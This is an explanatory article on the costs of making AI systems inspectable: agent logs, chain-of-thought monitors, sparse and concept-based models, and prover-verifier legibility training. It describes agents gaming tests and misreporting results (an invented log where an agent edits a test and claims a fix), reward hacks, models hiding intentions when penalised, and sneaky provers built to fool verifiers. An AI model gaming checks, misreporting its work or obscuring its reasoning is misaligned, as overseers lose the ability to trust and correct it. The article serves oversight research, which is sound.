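# Trading AI capability for scrutability: interpretable models, slower agents and AI review of long logs

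## What makes an AI system open to inspection, and what does inspection cost?

Scrutability is how well people, with or without tools, can find out what an AI system did and why. A program that scores loan applications by adding up a few weighted facts is easy to check by hand. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, computes its answers with billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, and people have to infer from indirect evidence why it gave a particular answer. Developers can often make such a system easier to inspect, but this usually makes it slower or less accurate, or takes more computing or human time.

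The effort of inspection matters more as companies give AI systems longer jobs. A person can read a chatbot's whole answer to a single question, but an AI system asked to repair a piece of software may return a finished program and a record of several hundred steps, most of which nobody will look at.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens of English are roughly 75 words. On its own, a model can describe how to delete a file but cannot delete one.

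An agent is an AI system that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this process as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress, acts with a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, keeps the loop running. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model as new text. The harness can also halt the loop until a person approves the next step. Further software, the scaffold, supplies particular tools, a memory or a planning module (many writers use "scaffold" for all of this software).

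Nearly everything in this loop passes through the harness as text, so recording it mostly means saving that text.

### What a log contains

That record is the log, also called a transcript. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), it includes the instructions the model received, its answers and written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as times, token counts and error codes. In the very short, invented example below, a company has asked an agent to repair a program that converts currencies.

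| Entry | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task instruction | One test of the currency program fails. Repair the program so that all tests pass. |
| 2 | Reasoning | The test expects 12.40 and the program returns 12.39. Probably a rounding error. |
| 3 | Tool call | Search convert.py for "round" |
| 4 | Tool output | Line 41: return round(total, 2) |
| 5 | Reasoning | Only one rounding step, at the end. Finding the cause could take long. If the test expected 12.39, it would pass. |
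| 6 | Tool call | In test_convert.py, replace 12.40 with 12.39 |
| 7 | Tool call | Run all tests |
| 8 | Tool output | 24 passed |
| 9 | Final output | Rounding error repaired. All 24 tests pass. |

Real logs are much longer. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 logs that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, collected from nine models working on cybersecurity puzzles. Most logs held between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran past 10,000 words. Whenever a model stopped calling tools, the harness (the software running the model) inserted a stock message telling it to carry on. The harness also left the model's earlier reasoning out of the messages it fed back at each step, so a reviewer could read reasoning that the model could no longer see.

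One log can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, a post about a log-reading tool from the research organisation Transluce. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 15 hours to read a log of 300,000 tokens, or about 225,000 words. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a puzzle, but that was an upper limit and is a poor guide to the typical length.

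### Actions, reasoning and activations

An inspector can look at what the agent did, at what it wrote while working, or at the numbers inside the model.

Actions and outputs come first because they are what affects the world. In the invented log, a reader who saw only the final output would accept it, although it is false. The tool calls show that the agent changed a test and left the program alone. Even that is not conclusive, because tests can contain mistakes and correcting one can be the right repair. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study that draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum that is enough only where a harmful action plainly incriminates the agent.

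The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, as in entries 2 and 5. Entry 5 settles the doubt about the edited test by showing that the agent never found the cause of the error. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second model reading this text caught agents subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes experiments in which reading only actions and outputs did far worse than reading the chain of thought.

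A model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to be a full account of how it reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among others, acknowledges that monitoring chains of thought misses some misbehaviour and warns that the method may be fragile. OpenAI's 2025 experiments give one reason for the warning. When researchers penalised a model for suspect reasoning, it stopped writing down its intentions but continued most of the misbehaviour.

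Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. People can't interpret them just by looking, so researchers use tools to read them. The simplest is the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples in which some property is present (the model is writing something false, say) and examples in which it is absent, and record the activations for each. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Such a probe might give entry 9 a high score for falsehood without showing what was false about it. Taylor and colleagues found that some commercial products were starting to use linear probes, but judged the more elaborate methods too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

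Logs do not normally store activations. Someone who has the model can recompute them by running the logged text through it, but an outsider with only the log cannot. When several agents work together, reviewers can also read the messages between them, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts separately from actions.

### Before release, in use and after an incident

Taylor and colleagues divide oversight by when it happens. In auditing, which takes place before release, testers put the model through trial situations to look for dangerous abilities or bad tendencies. A slow method does little harm here because no customer is waiting for the agent to finish. But a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real work.

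A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's behaviour and flags what looks wrong. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors during training, testing and deployment. IT Brief Australia describes one at OpenAI that reviews the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of the end of each interaction. Because the review happens after the interaction, it can alert a security team quickly but can't prevent the action.

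After an incident, the log is often the main evidence for investigators. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to independently assess what the agents had done. They published their assessment as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A thorough inquiry would need much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, run the models and reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. A developer that did not keep the records cannot supply some of this afterwards.

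### Reconstructing an action and understanding it

For agents, auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Legibility means that they can understand why the agent chose a particular tool, what plan a step belonged to and which piece of information changed its course. A log of 800 messages full of machine code may be perfectly auditable but close to illegible. An agent's closing summary is easy to understand, but nobody can check it without the underlying entries, and entry 9 of the invented log shows how wrong such a summary can be.

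Lawyers and regulators use "auditability" more broadly. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Their definition covers documentation, the origin of training data and the organisation's conduct as well as the logs, and it can apply to a system whose inner workings nobody can explain. They point out that the EU's AI Act already requires technical documentation and archived logs. A company could meet such duties with records that no person can follow, so good record-keeping does not by itself make a system scrutable.

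### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss a bad run or flag a harmless one. Suppose researchers prepare 1,000 runs, 20 of which they know are bad, and have a monitor read them all.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even with these rates, only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, identify a real problem. If only two in every 1,000 cases were bad, instead of 20, about one in thirty alarms would identify a real problem at the same rates.

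Monitors commonly score each run, and the developer sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold might catch 19 of the 20 bad runs but also flag 196 harmless ones. At twenty minutes per flagged run, review time would grow from about 22 hours to about 72. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate.

Calculating either rate also requires knowing which runs were bad, and outside an experiment nobody knows that. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, with none at the highest level in real conversations. That is few enough for people to follow up, but it is impossible to tell from those numbers how many bad runs the monitor missed.

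### The four prices

The drawback people most often have in mind is lower accuracy. If a developer restricts a model to a form that people can follow, or trains it to explain itself in a certain way, the model may get more answers wrong or finish fewer tasks.

Checking each action before it runs slows an agent down. If an agent takes 400 actions and each requires a 30-second check first, it spends three hours and twenty minutes waiting. Checking the log afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it happens too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

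Inspection requires more computing because a monitor has to read what the agent wrote, and sometimes because the agent has to write more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's later experiments, gives an example. A developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller, equally capable model that reasons at greater length. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing in total.

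Reviewers' time is the hardest of the four to buy in quantity. If each of AISI's 6,390 logs ran to 10,000 words, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take more than 4,000 hours. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own tests for cheating, it judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and used AI reviewers to help. This replaces some of the human hours with computing, but people then have to decide how far to trust the AI reviewers.

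### Why expect a trade-off, and why it is not a law

The general argument is short. Let *X* be all the systems a developer could build with a given budget, *S* the smaller set of those that people can inspect to some required standard, and *A(x)* the ability of system *x*. The best system in *S* cannot be better than the best in *X*:

max *A(x)* over *S* ≤ max *A(x)* over *X*

Requiring AI systems to be open to inspection can only reduce the designs developers can choose from, while competition pushes them towards whatever performs best, whether or not people can follow it. The Frontier Model Forum represents large AI developers, and its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could take away the insight that readable reasoning now gives. According to AISI, this could happen through a design that lets a model reason entirely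 in its internal state, with no text to read.

However, the two sides of the inequality are equal if the most capable system is one that people can inspect. In that case, requiring inspectability does not reduce capability. Today's language models come fairly close to this in one respect. They write out their reasoning because doing so helps them with hard tasks, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning is also easier to monitor.

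Some inspection costs little because the evidence already exists. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI systems leave logs, chains of thought and activations, which make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. An employer could hardly record and read everything an employee thinks and types, but could feasibly do so with an agent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI in government decisions, argues that if auditing a decision costs less than making it, an auditing system could check every case, while human supervisors can only check a sample. The paper says auditing will probably cost less in most cases, but that the auditor may introduce errors of its own.

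The inequality also compares the best possible systems, while real systems have faults that inspection can find. In AISI's study, the logs showed that one model often refused the task. It hardly engaged with the puzzle in about 30% of its attempts, and across 710 attempts it called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times, typically to say that it could not comply. Scores alone would have made this look like a lack of skill. Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the set-up required one nearly every time, and AISI thought that better-worded prompts might raise the figure. If a fix like that works, reading the logs has helped the developer build a more capable agent.

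## How much accuracy is lost when a model is built or trained to be understood?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to 20 percentage points or more, and some methods preserve accuracy only by using far more computing. The loss depends largely on what people want to understand. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan needs a model whose workings people can follow, while a student checking a calculation needs only a solution that is easy to verify, however the model arrived at it.

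### Is a simple model less accurate?

Statisticians were writing about a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in the 1990s. Real patterns tend to be complicated, so a model simple enough for a person to follow may have to leave part of them out. A widely shared chart, originally from a presentation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, presents the trade-off as a general rule. Much of the policy debate has been about when to accept the loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a fair procedure for allocating resources could justify some loss, while London argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanations in medicine.

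Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain "black box" models, whose workings nobody can follow. She disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate. She said there is often no gap in accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as income, age and number of missed payments. A short list of rules or a points system may predict from such a table about as well as a much more complicated model.

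Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, uses set theory to state exactly when a trade-off exists. Let *H* be all the models that a learning method could produce, *L(h)* the error of model *h* on the available data, and *h\** the model with the lowest error. The accurate models are those whose error exceeds the lowest by no more than a small tolerance *ε*:

*H_A* = { *h* in *H* : *L(h)* ≤ *L(h\*)* + *ε* }

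Let *H_C* be the models that people can interpret. Interpretability costs accuracy only if *H_A* and *H_C* have no model in common.

Suppose the best model misclassifies 10% of loan applicants and the bank regards half a percentage point as negligible. The set of accurate models, *H_A*, then contains every model with an error rate of up to 10.5%. A points system that misclassifies 10.3% is in both *H_A* and the set of interpretable models, so the bank loses practically no accuracy by using it. If the best points system instead misclassifies 13%, requiring interpretability lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points.

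Whether a model can be both accurate and simple depends on the dataset, so somebody has to look for a simple model and measure its error. Many different models often perform about equally well on the same data, and they can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. This favours Rudin's view, because a larger number of accurate models makes it more likely that one of them is simple.

The answer also depends on how large *ε* is and which models count as interpretable, and the formula leaves both choices open. A bank that tolerated 3 percentage points of extra error would find no trade-off in the second example either, because it had set *ε* higher. Researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable. A points system with six entries is easy to follow, but one with 600 may not be.

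Fazelpour also warns against equating a model's accuracy with the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. A loan officer who understands a slightly less accurate model might notice that it relies on an outdated income figure and overrule the model. Giving up some accuracy in the model could then improve the final decisions.

Rudin's claim about structured data doesn't carry over easily to language models. Text doesn't come already divided into columns, and nobody has written a points system that can fix a computer program. Researchers who want a readable language model therefore start with a neural network and try to make its internal structure more orderly.

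### Setting most of the connections to zero

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary, "dense" network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. One explanation for why such networks are hard to understand is superposition, in which the network spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

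Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this at OpenAI. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and forced almost all of the weights to zero:

1. Training starts with a dense network and adjusts its weights in the usual way after each batch of text.
2. After each adjustment, the training program keeps the largest weights in every part of the network and sets the rest to zero.
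3. The program gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remains.

With so few connections available, a neuron can draw on only a few others, and spreading a concept widely becomes expensive for the network.

To measure whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the network as it could while the model still performed well, freezing each removed unit at its average value. The researchers call the remaining network a circuit and count its connections, assuming that a smaller circuit is easier to understand. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in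 a dense model with equal predictive performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether the mark is single or double. A later step looks back over the text for the opening mark and copies its type to where the closing mark belongs. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits, but it largely failed when they removed only the circuits.

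By studying another circuit, the researchers predicted an error that test scores alone would not have explained. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. However, each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had picked these tasks for their apparent simplicity.

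Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models of equal capability, so the disadvantage of sparsity appears mostly as extra computing. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as the dense ones. A developer unwilling to use that much has to accept a weaker model, since setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes its predictions worse.

Enlarging the network without adding non-zero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even a modest language model has billions. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also say advanced models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a problem that more computing would not solve.

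It may be possible to keep the dense model and use a sparse one to understand it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The evidence so far is limited to these two simple behaviours in a four-layer network. If the method worked on large models, developers would have to train a second, readable model, but the model they use would not lose any capability.

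Work published in 2026 has made models easier to understand for a given loss of accuracy, but it has less clearly reduced that loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a small dense comparison model. But the same weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining each weight separately doesn't explain the whole model.

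*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activity instead of connections. In some layers, only the few most active neurons pass on a signal, and most neurons then respond to one recognisable concept. A curve fitted to these models suggests that making the network moderately wider compensates for even extreme sparsity. That would require far less than a hundredfold increase in computing, but the paper presents its models as a testbed for interpretability methods, and it is not yet known whether the curve holds for a large commercial model. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the heavy computing requirements and the limit of tens of millions of weights as open problems for weight-sparse training, but it relies on the work of Gao and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent test.

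### Making a model predict through named concepts

A developer can decide in advance which concepts a model should use, as in the concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, a model that identifies birds would first estimate concepts such as "red wings" and "curved beak" from the photograph, then predict the species from those estimates alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the species. If the model makes a mistake, a person can see which concept was responsible.

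This design can lose accuracy because the list never covers everything that matters. If two species differ only in the shape of their feet and the list doesn't mention feet, the model can't tell them apart. Training may also lead the model to encode extra information in the concept values, so that the value for "red wings" also carries information about feet. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it improves accuracy but makes the explanation misleading.

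The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a list of more than 33,000 concepts. Software extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged similar tags and labelled the training text passage by passage. In a pilot study, human raters scored how well the concept names fitted the evidence, giving automatically written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50.

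In an ordinary language model, the main network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, *h*. A final layer turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. (Steerling fills in several masked tokens at a time, but the principle is the same.) Between the main network and the final layer, Guide Labs inserted a module that splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of the named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of concepts that the model formed during training and that have no names, and *r* is whatever remains. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of any token *y* splits in the same way, where *W_y* is the list of weights for that token:

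score of *y* = *k · W_y* + *u · W_y* + *r · W_y*

A user can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. Several training measures push the model to use these concepts properly. Training penalizes the model for detecting the wrong concepts in a passage and for having unnamed concepts that duplicate the named ones. It also randomly drops *r* so that the model learns to work without it, and often replaces the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels, which discourages leakage.

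Guide Labs trained pairs of models smaller than Steerling, with and without the concept module, using two network designs and amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. According to Madsen and colleagues, the module adds a small amount of predictive error that doesn't grow with scale. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows. These are the developer's own measurements, and the fitted curves are quite uncertain. Steerling's predictive error was 2.72, somewhat higher than the 2.61 forecast from the curve.

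The comparison with other companies' models is harder to interpret. Steerling's average score on standard tests is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. The extra computing probably accounts for part of the gap, as do some of Guide Labs' training decisions that had nothing to do with interpretability. For instance, the training text contained little mathematics and code. An unsuitable training schedule also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, though further training recovered much of the loss. The 10% gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. The pairs of smaller models are better evidence because the models in each pair differ only in the module.

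Guide Labs tried removing the remainder *r*, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, but the model lost so much capability that it put *r* back. This suggests that a fully readable model would lose considerably more capability than the finished one did. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the token scores. The share that a person can read is lower, because nobody has named the concepts in *u*. The remainder also helps explain why the measured loss is small. Because *r* is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original *h*, and after training the module takes no information away from the final layer.

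The module also sits at the end of the network, so it gives people an exact account of the last step and little else. It can show that a concept such as "legal threat" made a word more likely, but not how the earlier layers activated that concept.

A test late in training raised doubts about how firmly the model relied on some of the concepts. Researchers strengthened one concept at a time and checked whether it appeared in the text. The concept came through more strongly than when the prompt asked for it, but the writing got noticeably worse, and about a third of the less frequent concepts failed to appear at any strength. Guide Labs said this was because the model had never encountered such interventions in training, and added them to a later phase.

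### Training a model to write checkable answers

If people only want to know whether a model's answer is right, the model has to show its work in a form that a less capable reader can verify, but its interior doesn't have to be readable. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property legibility, using the word more narrowly than people who study agents do. A solution is legible in this sense if a reader can tell whether it is correct, even if the model found the answer in a different way from the one shown.

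The researchers, then at OpenAI, first showed that ordinary training can make a model's solutions illegible. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

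Their remedy is a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier with either correct solutions (the helpful role) or incorrect ones (the sneaky role). Without the sneaky role, the verifier would see only unintentional mistakes and might learn to trust any solution that looked tidy.

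Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the provers of all earlier rounds, and the researchers know the right answers.
2. The prover practises both roles on a separate set of problems, and the new verifier scores its solutions.

Both models then go back to their starting state. Only the collection of solutions grows, so each new verifier trains on a wider range of tricks.

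The reward depends on *d*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role.

| Role | Solution | Reward if *d* is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | *d* | −1 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −*d* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | *d* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −*d* | −1 |

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average thus earns the helpful prover 0.8, but would earn the sneaky prover −0.8. Any unconvincing solution earns −1, whether or not it is correct, so the prover can't ignore the verifier. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first and convincingness second, but it worked less well, possibly because the two roles quickly developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

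Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right and believed, and no sneaky prover could get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this ideal corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, but the proof doesn't guarantee that real neural networks will reach it. In practice, verifiers did become harder to fool. When the researchers trained new models solely to deceive them, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing resisted every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers ten times smaller remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round after the initial one.

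The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. Training worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, the prover's solutions became repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the mathematics was good but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they don't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. A developer who wants answers that people can check would need a verifier with weaknesses like people's, and there is no obvious way to know the right size in advance for a new subject.

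### The legibility tax and the human judges

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a model trained to give answers a weaker checker can verify got 60% of grade-school problems right, while a model trained only for correctness got 80%. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Twenty percentage points is a lot on problems at this level, since the legible model makes twice as many errors.

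In return, people could judge its solutions better. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to decide within 45 seconds whether a solution was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The contractors' accuracy and speed improved from one training round to the next. By the end, they could assess the model's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics and was much weaker at solving the problems. Although no person took part in the training, making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check quickly.

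All the test problems came from one set of fairly easy mathematics questions. The researchers also left out problems for which a model had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third in each round, so the contractors didn't see the easiest or the hardest cases. The test doesn't show how well people with more time would do on a long proof or a large program.

The evidence on deliberately wrong solutions is weaker still. The paper reports that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or become tired. If the result is correct, a developer who trains for legibility in this way also ends up with a model that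 is skilled at writing convincing mistakes, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions.

The accuracy lost to legibility may be smaller than it looks. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, and a clear explanation is not necessarily the best way to work out a problem. People often need several pages of rough notes before they can write a clean solution. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to make the result readable. They also noted that the model trained only for correctness would have been easier to read, though less accurate, if they had stopped its training earlier.

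### One model to solve and another to explain

Kim and Lee at KAIST tried the first suggestion. They trained a solver only to get correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

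The game otherwise resembles the original one. A faithful translator earns rewards for convincing solutions that end in the solver's answer, and a sneaky translator earns them for convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer. The researchers tell the sneaky translator the correct answer, which it must avoid, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem first. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator instead loses reward for making it more convincing than average.

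Kim and Lee tested small models on 1,024 mathematics problems. The solver and translator had seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the combined system lost almost no accuracy. However, it uses more computing because it has to write out two solutions for every problem.

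The comparison with the single model probably overstates the translator's advantage. In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, making solutions legible lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in OpenAI's experiment. They used different models and a different training algorithm, and ended the game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also point out that their single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the loss. If so, letting the model reason first might recover much of the accuracy without a separate translator.

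It is also unclear how legible the translations are, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In one of their published examples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total, which is 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator states that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator presents the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which solution is right. Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and more structured during training, but in this example the shorter version omits the step a checker most needs.

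### Does a translation show how the answer was reached?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's original solution, so a faithful translation need not show how the solver reached that answer. Their instructions tell the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver guessed the right answer, the translator could supply a textbook solution and earn the full reward.

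In mathematics, it may be acceptable not to know how a model reached its answer, because a person who has checked every step of a proof can tell that it is valid however it was found. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how a model actually reasoned, whether well or badly.

Relying on a translated explanation is less acceptable when the reasons for an action matter. An agent's decision to delete a file or change a test rarely comes with a proof that can be checked line by line, and investigators may need the original reasoning to learn what the agent was trying to achieve. A developer who uses a translator should therefore store the solver's text as well. That text may be hard to read if training rewarded only correct answers, and keeping it useful to a monitor can require a further tradeoff, called the monitorability tax.

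Suppose a translator worked from the log of the agent that edited a test instead of fixing the currency program. The translator could argue clearly and plausibly that 12.39 was the correct figure, and leave out that the agent had never found the cause of the error.

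## What does it cost to keep a model's written reasoning useful to a monitor?

Researchers at OpenAI have used the term "monitorability tax" for two different trade-offs developers make to keep a model's chain of thought informative. In one, the developer forgoes the temporary improvement it could get by rewarding the model for clean-looking reasoning during training, because the reasoning might then stop revealing misbehaviour. In the other, the developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and pays for the extra computing.

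Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour from the material the monitor is given. The property can be misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test, or something harmless, such as using a hint. A better monitor can therefore raise monitorability without any change to the agent.

### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

Today's reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

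*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a search for reward hacking during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model worked as an agent on programming tasks and earned its reward by making all of a program's tests pass. It discovered two hacks that worked almost everywhere. It could end the program early, before all the tests had run, or raise a signal that made the testing software skip the tests.

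The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a simple instruction to look for such tricks. One version read only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also read its chain of thought. Both hacks leave recognisable code behind, so the researchers could later find nearly every case with a plain text search and count how many each version had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Alarms that were right (approximate) |
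|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor that could read the model's reasoning missed 5% of the hacks, compared with 40% for the monitor that couldn't. The last column understates how well both monitors did, because an alarm about a third kind of cheating counts as a mistake there.

These two hacks were so common that people would soon have noticed them without the monitor. The researchers spotted the early exits about as quickly as the monitor did. The monitor was more useful for hacks specific to a single task. In one case the agent found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had forgotten to delete, converted it back into readable code and copied it. In another it wrote a fake version of a whole software library so that the tests would pass. Nobody knows how many such hacks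 the monitor missed, since no text search can find them all.

Baker and colleagues offer a reason why a model's reasoning reveals so much. The model learns to write from human text, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever reasoning makes a rewarded answer more likely. If the model has just written that a task looks hard and that it could skip some tests, code that skips the tests becomes a more natural continuation. Because that reasoning helps produce the hack, training creates no pressure to remove it as long as the reward depends only on the result.

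### Rewarding clean reasoning

If a monitor can recognise bad intentions in a model's reasoning, a developer might be tempted to train them away. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model in the same kind of programming task. To measure cheating automatically, they left the tests editable but instructed the agent not to change them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits to the tests.

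The researchers trained two agents. One earned its reward by passing the tests. The other also had to avoid setting off the monitor, which in this experiment read only the chain of thought.

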